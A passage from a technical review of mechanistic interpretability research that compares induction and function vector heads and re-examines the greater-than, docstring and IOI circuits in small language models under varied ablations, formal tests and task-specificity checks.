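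The few-shot comparison is also biased towards function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads by how much they improve answers to few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. We should therefore expect function vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Choosing and testing heads on separate tasks guards against overfitting to particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The control for overlap is also limited, because if a head scores high on both measures, leaving it intact shows that the head matters, but not which of its two functions is responsible.

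These results also do not overturn Crosbie and Shutova's findings. Their largest effects came from letter patterns and arbitrary labels, whereas Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 19 natural language tasks. Function vector heads may have contributed to Crosbie and Shutova's effects, since they did not control for overlap between those heads and induction heads. But a model could also rely on induction for abstract patterns and on function vectors for familiar tasks.

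### How separate are the two types?

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had started with high induction scores, which then declined, but no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, but also consider that some heads may do both jobs.

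*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) bears on the stepping-stone idea. Its training method discourages copying from the context by leaving selected positions out of the loss. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66% or 89%, depending on the version, but the models still learned more abstract tasks from examples. Few-shot learning therefore does not require strong copying, although the models kept some copying ability, which could still have helped.

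*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) also complicates the division into two types. It selected heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they were to the labels in the examples, and found that some opposed the right answer. Removing a group that contains both helpful and opposing heads measures only their net effect, as with the name movers and negative name movers in IOI.

The overlap also depends on what counts as induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied heads in Gemma 2-2B that continue an abstract pattern, such as ABA, instead of repeating particular tokens. Earlier work had reported that these "symbolic induction heads" largely coincide with function vector heads, with a correlation of 0.82. Adding a function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86% for the pattern ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB. With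 the vector still added, zeroing seven symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy to 65% for ABA but left it at 89% for ABB. The vector could apparently replace all of those heads' contribution for ABB, but only part of it for ABA.

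## Which other circuits held up?

A circuit can hold up under a changed intervention in several senses. A new search may find the same components, the components may still seem to carry out the same algorithm, or the circuit may get a similar score. Holding up in one sense does not guarantee holding up in another. For example, Miller and colleagues changed the IOI circuit's score from 87% to about 150% while keeping its heads fixed.

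### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 small usually completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured this with the probability difference

$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

where $s$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of the end year $y$. The average over 10,000 prompts was 81.7%. They then used path patching with partner prompts in which the start year ends in 01. Nearly every end year is valid after 1701, so a component that receives this input no longer helps to rule out the years up to 32.

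The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of later years, and layer 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after the start. Layer 8 affects the output mainly through the other three MLP layers. A single neuron in layer 10 can't make the comparison, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of boosts, but the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of it.

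When everything outside the circuit received the 01 prompts, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When only the circuit received them, it fell to −36.6%, so the model favoured invalid years. It is less clear how the MLP layers compare the years. Their inputs are arranged in numerical order, but ablating the dimensions that show this order changed little. Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that the layers simply look up memorised answers.

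Zhang and Nanda retested the attention heads by restoring one at a time on 300 prompts. The table shows how many of their three metrics detected each head in the published circuit.

| Head | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.10 | 3 | 3 |
| 8.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 8.11 | 3 | 0 |
| 9.1 | 3 | 3 |

Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appear in all six settings. With probability or KL divergence, noise detected five of the published circuit's seven heads, whereas token replacement never detected more than four. Zhang and Nanda nevertheless describe the noise results as out of line with the circuit. The problem with noise is that it also detected nine heads outside the circuit across the three metrics, compared with two for token replacement.

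This retest did not cover the MLP layers, which are thought to make the comparison. Changing the prompts gives better evidence for the algorithm. Hanna and colleagues kept the original circuit and ablated everything else while GPT-2 small completed new kinds of prompts. The circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about when an event started and ended, and 88.9% on sentences about a range of prices. It recovered only 67.8% on a list of increasing years, but adding MLP layer 7 and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

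Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit also explains a mistake. GPT-2 small should complete "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" with a number below 32, but it uses the circuit and gives one above. This is fairly strong support for their account, because a circuit that merely fitted the original task wouldn't be expected to explain errors on another one. But the model doesn't use the circuit everywhere it would help. It completes "1732 is smaller than 17" with 32, using other heads and MLP layers.

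### The docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Janiak found their docstring circuit in a four-layer model with no MLP layers. The prompt is a Python function followed by the start of its documentation. If the function's arguments include "file", "run" and "client", in that order, and the documentation has already described the first two, the model should write "client" next. It gets such prompts right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

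In the function definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass information about "run" to the position of "client". In the documentation, head 1.4 acts as an induction head and brings information about "run" to the last position. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use both signals to attend to "client" and copy it to the output. These four heads and four supporting heads form a circuit. When Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of all other heads, the circuit reached 42% accuracy. Adding heads 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3 raised accuracy to 58%.

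Zhang and Nanda detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 in all six of their settings. Noise again produced a longer list. With logit difference, it detected eight heads at the two main token positions, two early heads elsewhere, and four heads with negative effects. Token replacement with logit difference detected extra heads, including 0.1 and 2.3. Those two were probably not false alarms, because they had improved the circuit's accuracy.

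The retest provides little evidence about the heads that carry "run". Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the answer in the function definition, so those heads should produce much the same output with or without the corruption. Heimersheim and Janiak had found them by corrupting the earlier arguments.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit by ablating edges, whereas the original test had replaced whole heads at all token positions with activations from other prompts. The circuit did much better when they replaced edges with mean activations than when they used activations from other prompts. They suggest that the result with means would have increased Heimersheim and Janiak's confidence in the circuit and the other result would have reduced it. Accuracy was also low when they left the circuit intact only at its specified token positions, so its heads seem to matter at other positions too.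 Heads 3.0 and 3.6 held up well, but the circuit's score depended on the ablation method, and the account of the algorithm is probably incomplete.

### IOI with both names repeated

The published IOI algorithm finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by inserting "Mary was happy" before the second "John". In another version they mentioned Mary three times. The table gives the average logit differences.

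| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

When both names occur twice, GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary", though less strongly. The published circuit does better than the full model, but only because of the ablation. The test removes every path into the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John", so "John" is the only name they can mark as repeated. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. The original prompts couldn't have revealed this, because only one name occurs twice in them.

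Nainani and colleagues then added edges that carry information from the repeated "Mary", which lowered the circuit's score below the full model's. The new circuits use all 26 original heads, and 92% and 85% of their edges come from the original circuit. These percentages are limited evidence of reuse, because the researchers built the new circuits by adding 10 and 20 edges to the original 110. Path patching on the new prompts provides better evidence, since it again identified the known name movers and S-inhibition heads and found no new name movers.

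The heads held up, but the simple algorithm did not. When both names occur twice, the full model's logit difference is 2.83 if "Mary" comes first and 1.20 if "John" does. This may be partly because previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first.

### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

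- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as to score below it.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

| Test | Two compiled models | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
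|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

These tests are strict, and a failure can be weaker evidence against a circuit than it seems. The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit can fail the independence test even if the rest of the model gets every prompt wrong, as long as the rest does worst where the full model is weakest. That could reconcile the greater-than circuit's failure with the −36.6% that Hanna and colleagues measured after corrupting it. A pass means only that the test found no clear violation.

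The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model. They still found the published circuits to be far from random subnetworks.

### Are circuits specific to their task?

When two tasks use the same components, researchers often conclude that the tasks share an algorithm. For example, Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. Li and Subramani, who cite this result, point out that a component might also appear in both circuits because the model needs it for every task.

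They tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half the prompts. They then compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing another task's. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

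$$\Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B$$

They used EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how attribution patching computes its gradients. Recurrence is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units and method | Recurrence | Gap with zeros (points) | Gap with means (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
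| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Removing the circuit for addition damages performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for those questions. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur from prompt to prompt. IOI is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This seems to be because the features that select the right name differ between prompts. In an experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that recurred across IOI prompts did no harm, but removing each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name.

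The circuits depended more on the search method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23. Studies could therefore report different components for the same task because they used different methods, or similar components for unrelated tasks because they used the same one.

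This is a serious problem for automated searches, but it doesn't apply equally to the older circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG circuits contained most of the model's 26 MLP layers, and removing those would probably damage any task. The test of the IOI circuit leaves the MLP layers running. RelP circuits contain more attention heads, yet in the Llama and Qwen models they were hardly more specific. Removing them did little more damage than removing random components, which left little room for the damage to differ between tasks.

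The hand-built circuits overlap too. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 belong to both the IOI and the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. In IOI they are induction heads, and they may well do the same in the greater-than task. The prompt ends in "17", so an induction head would attend to the digits that follow the earlier "17" in the start year. If so, these heads contribute to both tasks, but we learn little about how the model compares two numbers from knowing that they are in the circuit.

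### What survived

| Circuit | What researchers varied | What survived | Not covered by these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Corruption, metric, wording of the prompt | Heads 7.10 and 9.1 in all six settings; most of the score on two similar tasks | Whether the MLP layers stand out under noise |
| Docstring | Corruption, metric, replacement value, nodes or edges, token positions | Heads 3.0 and 3.6 in all six settings | Whether heads 1.4 and 2.0 stand out when noise corrupts the earlier arguments |
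| IOI | All of these, plus the direction of patching and the number of repeated names | The link between S-inhibition heads and name movers; all 26 heads reused when both names repeat | Whether a search from scratch returns the same edges when both names repeat |
| Induction heads | Replacement value, blocked attention, metric, model size | Their existence and their role in copying patterns | Ablations in models above 20 billion parameters |
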